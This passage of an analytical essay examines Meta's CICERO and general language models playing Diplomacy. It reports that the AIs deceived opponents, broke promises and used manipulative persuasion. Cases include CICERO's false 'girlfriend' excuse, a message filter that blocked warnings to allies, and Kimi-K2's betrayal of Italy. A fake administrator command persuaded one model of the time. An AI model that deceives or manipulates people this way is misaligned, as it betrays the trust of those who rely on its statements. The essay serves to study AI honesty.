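Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO passed as a human player. During the 40 games, no player sent a message suggesting they thought they were playing with an AI, though one voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game. WebDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers didn't reveal CICERO's presence in these games until the study had ended.

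Bakhtin and colleagues hid CICERO's presence from the other players because, in earlier experiments with no-press Diplomacy, some players had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. Secrecy made the scores a fairer measure of play, but it also made it much easier for CICERO to pass as human. The players were busy, could not see usernames, and had little reason to look for a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped to hide CICERO's mistakes, as did their similarity to mistakes people sometimes make.

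Hiding that CICERO was an AI may also have improved its results. Mowshowitz points out that a betrayed human may devote the rest of the game to revenge, which discourages others from attacking. He judged that CICERO retaliates far less than a person would, but opponents who thought it was human had no way of knowing that.

### Measuring persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied CICERO's messages separately from its game results. To tell whether a message changed a player's mind, they asked people to enter their planned orders before each turn's negotiations. For CICERO, they recorded the intents that its planner passed to its language model.

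A program then extracted proposed moves from the messages by translating each one into abstract meaning representation, a standard notation for who does what to whom. To train it, annotators hand-translated 8,878 passages from Diplomacy conversations. About half contained nothing about moves. Most of the rest left out something the program needed, such as where a unit was, because the players could see it on the map.

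The researchers count a message as persuasive if it suggests a move that the recipient had not planned but then orders. If player $i$ suggests action $a$ to player $j$, the condition is

$$a\notin A_j^{\text{planned}}\quad\text{and}\quad a\in A_j^{\text{final}}.$$

Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea and England suggests Sweden instead. England has persuaded Germany if Germany then orders the fleet to Sweden, but not if Germany had already planned to go there.

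This measure is sensible but narrow. It would credit England even if Germany changed its plan because of something France said. It also misses cases where a player agrees to a long alliance without changing any orders that turn. In a check on about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases the program flagged as persuasion were genuine, and it found 72% of the genuine cases. The program looked back only one message, so it often missed agreements that players reached through a long discussion.

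### CICERO against itself

The researchers first ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven countries. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. In 60 games, the three sent CICERO's normal messages. In another 60, only the parts of their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games, matched by country and year but usually irrelevant to the position.

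Playing France rather than Russia, the middling country, was worth 2.8 extra supply centers (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best form of communication, which was restricted to game actions, was worth only 0.2 centers more than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). The choice of country therefore mattered about 14 times as much as the type of message. That ratio is very imprecise, because the benefit of sensible messages could be zero or as high as 0.9 centers, which would reduce the ratio to about three. A benefit of 0.9 centers would not be trivial, since players hold about five on average.

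Copies of CICERO are also poorly suited to this test because they share the same habits and can often coordinate without talking. Brown and colleagues found that sending more messages to CICERO made almost no difference to the outcome. People probably respond to talk more than CICERO does, but less than the imitation agents that any talkative player could exploit.

### CICERO against people who knew

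Wongkamjan and her colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the remaining seats. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game, and told them a computer was playing. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The number of supply centers at the end of the game is a better measure, because it compares CICERO with people who played the same country.

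| Country | CICERO's average centers | Human average centers |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 |

CICERO did better than people when playing every country, though only slightly better as Italy. The researchers suggest that people can keep up when playing countries that require careful coordination, such as Italy with its mix of fleets and armies. The samples are too small to put much weight on these differences, since people played France 14 times and England only five.

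CICERO was less persuasive than the people it was beating. Both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. CICERO's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other. People's attempts to persuade CICERO succeeded 8.6% of the time, and attempts between copies of CICERO succeeded 7.0% of the time.

CICERO partly made up for its lower success rate per attempt by sending more messages. Based on the message counts, it sent each human opponent about 26 messages per game, while people sent each other about 16. If 8% of messages were persuasion attempts in both cases, CICERO changed a given person's move about 0.22 times per game, and another person did so about 0.27 times. These rough estimates suggest that the gap was much smaller over a whole game than per attempt. The program also rarely detected persuasion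 by anyone, so the measure leaves most of the negotiation unexplained.

Knowing about the bot may also have made people less willing to listen to it. After the games, 52% of survey responses disagreed that the respondent could make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for making plans with other players. CICERO's proposals may have been worse, or people may have discounted them because they came from an AI. The experiment can't show which, because no participant believed that all the opponents were human.

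Players also guessed which opponents were CICERO. The researchers scored the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of bots that players identified, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The researchers conclude that people who know about such agents can reliably identify CICERO.

The final score is weaker evidence that players could recognize CICERO than it seems. About two thirds of each person's opponents were CICERO, so someone who accused all six would be right two thirds of the time and identify every bot, for an F-score of 0.8. Players who had faced CICERO before did better than newcomers, which suggests they had learned to recognize it, though they may just have made more accusations. In just 29% of survey responses, players agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

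### How much did talking help?

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which introduces a system for testing any language model on the game, cites the study by Wongkamjan and her colleagues as showing that CICERO succeeded mainly through strategy. The human games support this fairly well. CICERO kept winning even though its opponents knew about it, had more time than in the league, and succeeded more often when they tried to persuade other players.

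Mowshowitz disagrees about CICERO's strengths, calling its tactics mediocre and its strategy lousy after watching one person play against six copies of it. He attributes its success largely to the format and to its avoiding common human mistakes, such as going quiet before a betrayal. Readers of his essay objected, citing DORA's results in two-player games. The supply-center results are better evidence than one game, and they support the readers' objection.

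Still, there is direct evidence that conversation helped CICERO cooperate with people. Brown and colleagues compared CICERO's final orders in the league games with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. CICERO coordinated its support orders with other players better after talking. It also coordinated them better than an agent that ignored messages, though not as well as pairs of humans did. The comparison does not show how many points this added to CICERO's score.

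Staying silent could work in CICERO's favor. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO. When CICERO planned something that would annoy an ally, its filters could reject every honest message about the plan, so it said nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologize for not seeing the ally's message in time. Zijlstra recalls that this worked surprisingly well, at least the first time, and the ally often kept cooperating.

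CICERO's silence could also backfire. In the game that Mowshowitz watched, the human player was Russia and had an agreement with CICERO, playing Austria, to stay out of Galicia. When CICERO didn't answer him one turn, he feared an attack and moved into Galicia himself, and the war that followed nearly destroyed him.

Talk is associated with success when people play each other. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in about 4,000 human games. All eight correlated with larger gains in supply centers over the game year. The strongest correlation was 0.24, for discussing specific moves, followed by 0.20 for building rapport. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers who held the same number of centers.

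A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains, and it doesn't show that talking caused them. A player whose attack is going well has more to discuss, and more people want to talk to them about it. The tactics were also closely tied to how much a player wrote, so the results may largely reflect talkativeness.

### Giving CICERO's advice to people

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving people CICERO's moves and messages separately. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues did this with 41 players in 12 games. Each turn, they randomly gave a player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

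Players who saw suggested moves gained slightly more supply centers than those who saw no advice. Players who saw only suggested messages did worse, but those who saw both did best, possibly because a message is useful only alongside the plan it serves. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice sometimes reflected CICERO's aims more than the player's. For example, CICERO could recommend hostile moves against someone the player wanted as an ally.

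Players rarely sent the suggested messages as written. Complete beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but only 6.3% of the messages, and experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages. Some players reworded a message or took an idea from it, so these figures understate the messages' influence. Even so, the experiment mostly tested the effect of reading CICERO's messages and provides little evidence about the effect of sending them.

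One player did better by ignoring CICERO's advice. Playing Italy, this player had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. CICERO suggested answering Russia's complaint by pretending not to understand it. The player instead asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city.

### Reading people from the board

These studies mostly compare moves with messages. This differs from comparing board play with understanding people, because an agent can predict and influence opponents through moves alone. Diplodocus, for example, outscored DORA in the no-press tournament without sending a message.

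Zijlstra describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home supply centers, which usually means war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical use but looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Its moves had changed what he expected, but the example doesn't show whether it had planned the betrayal when it first supported him.

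The board can also help to expose a lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used CICERO's estimates of future scores to look for offers that are too good to be true. Suppose Austria asks Italy for help and promises a move in return. Their method calculates three quantities:

- **Bait:** how much Italy would gain by agreeing if Austria kept its promise.
- **Switch:** how much Italy would lose if it agreed and Austria broke the promise.
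- **Edge:** how much Austria would gain from Italy's help if Austria followed its own plan instead.

If Italy's expected score is 0.16 under its own plan, 0.20 if both cooperate and 0.10 if Austria betrays it, the bait is 0.04 and the switch is 0.10. A classifier combines the three quantities with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, the classifier caught 19 of the 80 and wrongly flagged one honest message. Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, so most of its warnings were false.

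The classifier missed 61 lies, and 41 of those contained no proposal that it could translate into moves. It is therefore good at recognizing some false offers but has little information to judge by when someone merely pretends to be loyal.

No experiment has measured how much CICERO's words add to its results against people. The most direct test would keep its planner fixed, vary what it can say, and leave its opponents unaware of the difference. Wongkamjan and her colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, with five to ten games in which CICERO could send people only messages about moves. So few games would not be enough to detect a moderate effect. If CICERO won seven of ten games instead of 20 of 24, the difference could easily be luck.

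## Did CICERO deceive its opponents?

CICERO left opponents with false beliefs that helped it win, so by some definitions it deceived them. There is no good evidence that it was planning to break its promises when it made them. Its designers built it to base each message on the move it was planning at the time, but it could change its plan after the next message without telling anyone.

### What Meta claimed and what its critics found

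Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Mike Lewis, a co-author, went further in a tweet quoted in the LessWrong essay *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He said that the team designed CICERO to "never intentionally backstab" and that its messages always match the moves it is planning at the time, though those plans sometimes change.

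The team defended this view in a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, posting as MetaAI_Official. One member wrote that CICERO "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents." Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, said it had lied only by accident. He had watched its plans as it played, and said that its messages matched its plans when it sent them and that it changed the plans later.

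Noam Brown, another author, said that the team filtered out the most extreme deception but that CICERO would still "strategically leave out information," according to Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*. Adam Lerer, also quoted in the LessWrong essay, said the team had abandoned deception partly because CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later.

For their survey *AI Deception*, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues went through the game transcripts and called CICERO "an expert liar." They accused it of premeditated deception, betrayal and outright falsehood, and said that the CICERO paper reported none of the examples they found. The survey later appeared in the journal *Patterns* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024). The CICERO team does not seem to have responded directly to its examples, and the statements above all predate the survey.

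### Definitions of deception

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. On the traditional definition, a liar says something she believes to be false and intends the listener to believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen drops the requirement of intention and defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. Both definitions require a speaker with beliefs, and whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial.

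Park and colleagues avoid that question by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. CICERO easily meets the condition about outcomes, since Brown, again posting as MetaAI_Official, confirmed on Reddit that it always tries to maximize its own score. The remaining question is whether it caused false beliefs systematically or only occasionally.

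A second LessWrong essay, *We need to talk about Cicero*, proposes a stricter test, in which a deceiver must have a stable goal and hide it. Suppose you and I are looking for a flat together. I am deceiving you if I have already signed for another flat and let you go on looking, but I have only changed my mind if I sign with you and back out a week later because of an unexpected job offer in another town.

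The loosest standard for deception is a broken commitment, meaning that a player's orders differ from what the player said they would be. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts this as deception regardless of motive, because the listener may act on the false information.

### The promise to England

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which CICERO played France. It discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, then told England that it would defend England there if anyone attacked. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before it promised England anything.

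That argument assumes that CICERO still had its plan with Germany when it wrote to England. A person probably would have kept the plan, but CICERO recalculates its move whenever it sends or receives a message. It could have favored the attack while talking to Germany, switched to supporting England while talking to England, and switched back when it returned to Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception.

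That explanation is less absurd as an account of how CICERO works. When CICERO chooses its own move, it gives a promise so little weight that a small change in its predictions can outweigh it. The promise may also have been an error, since the filter for messages that contradict CICERO's plan missed some.

We could tell whether the promise was a lie in the traditional sense or part of a stable hidden plan if we knew what move CICERO was planning when it wrote to England, but Park and colleagues report only the messages.

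CICERO's last message to Germany is harder to excuse. In it, CICERO remarked that England thought it had France's support. By then CICERO no longer planned to keep its promise to England, but England still believed it, which made the attack more likely to succeed. This fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception if CICERO did such things regularly, even if it was sincere when it made the promise.

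### The demilitarized zone

In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both sides keep their units out of, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. A reader's comment on *Meta AI announces Cicero* describes a similar case in a video of another game. Playing Austria, CICERO tells Russia that it will keep Galicia demilitarized, then moves an army there less than a minute later in the video.

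Replanning can easily produce this behavior, because CICERO can agree to stay out while that is its best move and then find a better one. The Galicia move clearly broke a commitment, but neither example shows that CICERO was lying when it agreed.

Human players also state a plan and then do something else. In one game in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. A human playing England truthfully said they were holding London, then sent the army to Edinburgh.

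Park and colleagues count such cases as dishonest because they think an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then kept. *We need to talk about Cicero* objects that this standard is too strict, since it would condemn even someone who gave fair warning before backing out. I think the objection is right, but it does little to defend CICERO, which tended not to give warning.

This was partly a result of CICERO's design. A filter scored messages by their effect on CICERO's expected score, and it could remove a warning that the deal was off because the warning would give England time to defend. The filter acted only occasionally, but it tended to block warnings when the listener most needed them. This bias is better evidence of *systematic* deception than any single transcript, because it comes from how CICERO chose its messages.

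CICERO's explanations are poor evidence of its motives. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Park and colleagues present this as CICERO explaining its deception, but the language model may simply have written what a person would say after an attack. The planner gives the model moves without the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the model was weak at explaining the reasoning behind complex actions.

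### The phone call

During one game, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where CICERO had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Replanning can't explain this message, because it had nothing to do with moves. The language model had learned from millions of messages written by people, who take phone calls, and none of the main filters checked claims about life outside the game. The nonsense classifiers were meant to catch messages that did not sound human, and this message sounded human.

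CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend was false, and it meets Sorensen's definition of a lie if a program can assert things. It is not clearly a lie in the traditional sense, because there is no sign that CICERO represented whether it had a girlfriend, let alone believed it had none. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped CICERO by making it seem human, which is plausible, but a single excuse doesn't establish a pattern of deception.

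Opponents were also systematically misled into the broader belief that CICERO was a person, but the researchers were responsible for this because they had chosen to hide its identity.

### How often CICERO broke its word

Hand-picked transcripts cannot show how common this behavior was. The 24 games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* give a better idea. Wongkamjan and her colleagues compared the promises in players' messages with the sender's final orders. They identified the promises with the same program they used to extract moves from messages.

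| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

CICERO broke its commitments to people about half as often per message as people broke theirs to each other. But it sent each opponent more messages than people did, so the gap over a whole game was much smaller, at about 0.20 broken commitments per human opponent for CICERO and 0.25 for people.

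The program was also wrong about half the time when it flagged a message. The researchers compared it with expert judgments on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, and the experts agreed with 20 of them (precision 0.51). It missed 8 of the 28 messages the experts flagged (recall 0.71).

If these error rates are the same for every sender, we can correct the figures by multiplying them by 0.51/0.71, or 0.72. This lowers CICERO's rate to about 0.55% and the rate between people to about 1.1%, so people still break twice as many commitments per message.

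But the program's error rates may differ between CICERO's messages and people's, and the researchers give only one set for all senders. If precision were 0.70 for CICERO's messages and 0.35 for people's, about 0.53% of messages in each group would be correctly flagged, and the gap would disappear. Precision could be lower for people if they phrase things in ways that the program misreads. In one case, Italy said it would make a certain retreat if dislodged from Serbia, and the program recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia.

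Other errors could make the measured gap too small. The program checks only for specific moves, so it misses false promises of friendship, which people often made. For example, a human playing Italy deceived CICERO by agreeing to an alliance, and the program found nothing to check. The results are decent evidence that CICERO was not unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player, but they can't establish that it was twice as honest as people.

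### Suspicion and lie detection

The players thought CICERO lied to them more often than other people did, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people.

These suspicions are weak evidence of how honest CICERO was, because the players were very bad at detecting lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies. The recipients made 162 accusations and caught five of those lies, so about 97% of the accusations were wrong. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies.

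Denis Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 Diplomacy messages for *It Takes Two to Lie*. Senders recorded whether they meant each message to be truthful, and recipients recorded whether it seemed so. A model that used the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that typical players struggle to recognize offers that are too good to be true, though skilled players learn to.

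Players may have suspected CICERO because they knew an AI was present, or because its messages made no sense. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Jonathan May, a co-author of the 24-game study, called what CICERO says over a game "garbage" and said it did not reflect what CICERO was doing. That seems too harsh given how rarely the program detected CICERO breaking a commitment, but players could easily mistake a confused or contradictory message for a lie.

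People also lied more often to CICERO than to each other. The published rates of 3.7% and 0.6% exaggerate the difference because both are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent, and people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. As a share of the messages sent to each type of recipient, lies made up about 5.3% for CICERO and 2.0% for people, a ratio of less than three instead of about six.

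The researchers suggest that players lied to CICERO because they believed it would not hold a grudge. The players were roughly right, since CICERO is not designed to punish anyone. However, Brown explained on Reddit that it may retaliate when all its moves have the same expected value, such as when it is certain to lose, because it then plays as a person would.

### What happens when agents punish broken promises

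An experiment with simpler agents shows why grudges matter. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built Diplomacy agents that could agree on contracts for the next turn instead of chatting. In one kind of contract, both sides promised not to attack each other's units or supply centers. Another kind specified every move both sides would make. The agents chose contracts by simulating the outcome of each and looking for deals that benefited both sides.

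When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated type of "deviator" chose its best move assuming that its partner would keep the agreement. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

CICERO chooses its moves in a similar way, but it also considers that its partner might break the deal too, and it gives a little weight to what a person would do.

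Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Others, called sanctioning agents, tried to harm the deviator for the rest of the game. They chose moves to maximize

$$V_i-\alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the deviator's, and $\alpha$ was set to 1. Suppose one move gives each of them a 20% chance, and another gives the agent 18% and the deviator 10%. An agent that cared only about winning would choose the first move. A sanctioning agent chooses the second, because 0.18 − 0.10 is greater than 0.20 − 0.20. It gives up two percentage points to cost the deviator ten.

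When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents. A deviator tuned to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents learned to wait until the immediate gain from cheating was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts. In games where it broke one, it did so late, on average around turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts. It won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

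Punishment therefore made honesty advantageous nearly all the time, even though no agent valued honesty for its own sake. The arrangement is not completely stable, since punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage and agents that kept learning might stop doing it. It also requires everyone to see exactly when someone has broken a contract, which is harder in ordinary Diplomacy, where players can disagree about whether someone has broken a vague promise of friendship.

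The sanctioning agents punished broken contracts regardless of the reason. An agent that made a contract in good faith and then changed its plan would have received the same punishment as one that had lied from the start. CICERO's planner ignored the anger that a broken promise would cause later, so it lacked the main reason these agents had to keep their agreements.

### What honesty about current plans guarantees

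If CICERO's language model follows its instructions, a message about the current turn describes the move CICERO would play if negotiations stopped at that moment. Such a message is useful to an ally, especially just before the deadline, when CICERO has little time left to change its plan.

CICERO is less likely to keep a promise it made earlier in a turn. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game in the league. If a game lasts until the end of 1908, that is about 18 messages per turn, and CICERO replans after each one. Suppose each new plan has a 5% chance of dropping the promised move, and CICERO never returns to a move it has dropped. After ten more messages, there is only a 60% chance that it still plans to make the promised move.

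CICERO's promises about later turns have even less basis in its plans, because it plans only its current move. When it offers a long alliance, it has no long-term plan that the offer could truthfully describe.

The writer Gwern, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that honesty is a property of a whole system and that a system with honest parts can still behave deceptively. He speculates that CICERO may have learned in training to favor true statements that tend to lead to profitable betrayals. It is unlikely to have learned to do this across several turns, because the model that estimates future scores was trained without any messages. Within a single turn, CICERO could favor such statements even without having learned to.

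Suppose CICERO, playing France, plans to withdraw from the English Channel and asks England to do the same. It makes this sincere offer because an English withdrawal would raise its expected score to 0.20. When England agrees, CICERO predicts that the English fleet will leave. It then plans again and finds that staying in the Channel and attacking would score 0.23. Its promise adds far less than the 0.03 difference to the value of withdrawing, so CICERO attacks. It never sent a message that contradicted its plan at the time, but England is just as exposed as if CICERO had intended to attack from the start.

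## How do general language models negotiate and keep promises?

General language models can play Diplomacy without any training for it, but they often fail to do what they promise. The four models that researchers checked broke 35% to 51% of their promises on average. Many of these failures may have been mistakes. But in simpler games, where researchers record a model's plan before it makes an announcement, models often announce one action when they are already planning another.

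CICERO used a planner to choose its orders and a language model to write its messages. A general model does both, and nothing forces its orders to match its messages. The media company Every pitted a dozen general models against each other in its AI Diplomacy project, partly to see whether systems designed as faithful assistants would keep their promises while competing.

### Playing through a text harness

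A harness is software that connects a language model to a game. Alexander Duffy and colleagues built one for *Democratizing Diplomacy* that turns the board into text. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest foreign units, and the routes to the nearest supply centers that Italy doesn't control. The model also receives a list of possible orders and its own notes from earlier turns.

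Each turn starts with three rounds of negotiation, in which the models simultaneously write private or public messages. Each model then summarizes what it has agreed to, what it intends to do, and whether it will keep its agreements. It also rates every other player on a five-point scale from enemy to ally, then writes its orders. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid answer, the harness prompts it again. If that also fails, the harness orders the unit to hold.

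In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined how long France survived, how many centers it held, and, if it won, how early. Larger models generally did better, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 41.2 and the small model Gemma 3 12B scoring 29.4.

The instructions also made a large difference. Small models tended to leave their units in place. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small that holding never wins and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards," it won nine games out of ten instead of three. Even the standard instructions tell each model to seek world domination and expand aggressively, so the results show how a model plays under particular instructions. A model told to value its reputation might keep more promises.

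Duffy and colleagues also ran games without messages. With negotiation, o3 outscored the runner-up, Kimi-K2, by 0.65 points (p = 0.79). Without it, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). They suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. But the p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points. The lead therefore grew by less than the change's standard error of about 2.8 points, so we can't tell from these games whether talking held o3 back.

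### How models try to persuade

To test persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over in one turn of negotiation, using a particular method of persuasion. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, played the other six countries. An attempt succeeded if a player stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

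Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and sincere apologies both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Turkey did best with a message disguised as an administrator's command to obey it, which succeeded 31% of the time.

These results come from one small target model, which may be unusually easy to fool. The researchers also measured only how players rated Turkey. A player gives up nothing by changing a rating, and could call Turkey neutral and still attack it.

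### How people and models negotiate

Li and colleagues compared models' negotiating tactics with people's. They grouped eight tactics using Aristotle's division of rhetoric into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. Discussing moves and sharing information about other players count as appeals to credibility. Reasoning about past or future moves is an appeal to logic. The five emotional tactics are building rapport, apologizing, expressing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring.

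The researchers chose Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to label the messages because it agreed best with three experts on a sample of 128 messages. It also agreed with the experts better than crowd workers did. They measured agreement with AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

AC1 can be misleadingly high when a tactic is rare. If 5% of messages contain an apology, a judge that never detects one still agrees with the experts on 95% of messages and has an AC1 of about 0.95. The judge's high agreement on apologies and compliments is therefore weak evidence that it can detect them.

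Li and colleagues also estimated how each tactic relates to gains in supply centers, controlling for message length. Discussing moves (0.54) and building rapport (0.51) had clearly positive coefficients, while personal thoughts (−0.05), sharing information (−0.15) and reassurance (−0.25) had negative ones. The researchers conclude that players were skeptical of emotional appeals, but building rapport is an emotional appeal too. Reassurance may also be more common when an alliance is in trouble, in which case its negative coefficient doesn't mean it backfires.

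To compare models with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three models reply to the last message in each. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models had trouble matching people's use of personal thoughts and reassurance.

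Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured it. They gave each tactic a 1 if it appeared and a 0 if it didn't, then divided by the number of sentences. A person who writes one friendly sentence scores 1 for rapport, while a model that writes the same sentence and adds four about strategy scores 0.2. Wordy models can therefore look less sociable than they are. The researchers also used cosine distance, which compares the tactics' proportions and is less sensitive to this problem.

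Their examples suggest that the difference is real, though. People teased each other, hedged, and brought up old agreements, while the models mostly wrote confident proposals and stock phrases about working together.

Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from periods when the players were gaining centers. This made the models' tactics more like those of human players, but the researchers didn't test the models in full games, so we don't know whether the training would help them win.

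### How often models break promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises four models made while playing France, in eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defensive promises, such as non-aggression pacts and offers of protection; neutrality promises to stay out of a conflict; offensive promises of joint attacks; and support promises to help another player's units. A second copy then checked whether France's next orders kept each promise.

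Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average rate of broken promises, at 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, at 51.2%. The rates varied greatly between types of promise:

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

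Kimi-K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini mainly because it was much more likely to break promises of defense and neutrality. The mix of promises explains little of the difference. About 48% of Kimi-K2's promises were offensive, a type every model tends to break, compared with 25% of Gemini's. But if Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type at its own rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

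These rates are far higher than CICERO's, but they aren't directly comparable. CICERO broke a commitment in fewer than 1% of its messages to people, and most of those messages contained no promise.

### Betrayal or confusion?

Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests that models understand the strategic consequences of their promises, keeping those that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit their freedom. I think incompetence explains much of it. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to give a specific unit the right order. A model that ordered every unit to hold would keep all its promises of neutrality and break all its promises of support, without meaning to betray anyone.

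The harness makes it especially difficult for a model to support other players. Its list of possible orders includes support for the model's own units but not for other players' units, and the instructions in *Democratizing Diplomacy* tell the model to work out those missing orders itself. The instructions also say that the model won't see the full negotiations when it writes its orders, so a promise it leaves out of its summary may be lost.

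Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, too few to explain why the models broke 60% to 78% of their offensive and support promises. But a model can also break a promise unintentionally, by forgetting it or by writing a valid order that supports the wrong move. For example, if a model carries out only half of the support it intends to give and breaks 70% of its support promises, it intended to keep 60% of them.

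The judges probably made mistakes too. The first judge was told to count "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises, along with offers such as "If you help me, I'll help you." If the other player doesn't help, the sender can also decline to help without breaking a promise, but the second judge's instructions don't cover this case. The second judge also checked only the next set of orders, so it could count a promise about a later turn as broken.

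In a reliability check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which implies they would have agreed 68% of the time by chance. All three judges were versions of GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they could easily have made the same errors.

Broken promises of neutrality are better evidence of betrayal. A model usually has to order or support a valid attack to break one, because an invalid order becomes a hold, which can't attack anyone. The models still broke these promises 10% to 30% of the time. Some of these cases may have come from losing track of the promise, but many were probably deliberate.

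One of Kimi-K2's games shows how hard it is to tell whether a model decided to break a promise or was no longer taking it into account. Playing France, Kimi-K2 offered Italy peace if it withdrew two armies and threatened war if it didn't. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 later invaded. In its private diary, it wrote that moving from Tuscany to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. So the attack was deliberate, but the quoted entry doesn't mention the agreement.

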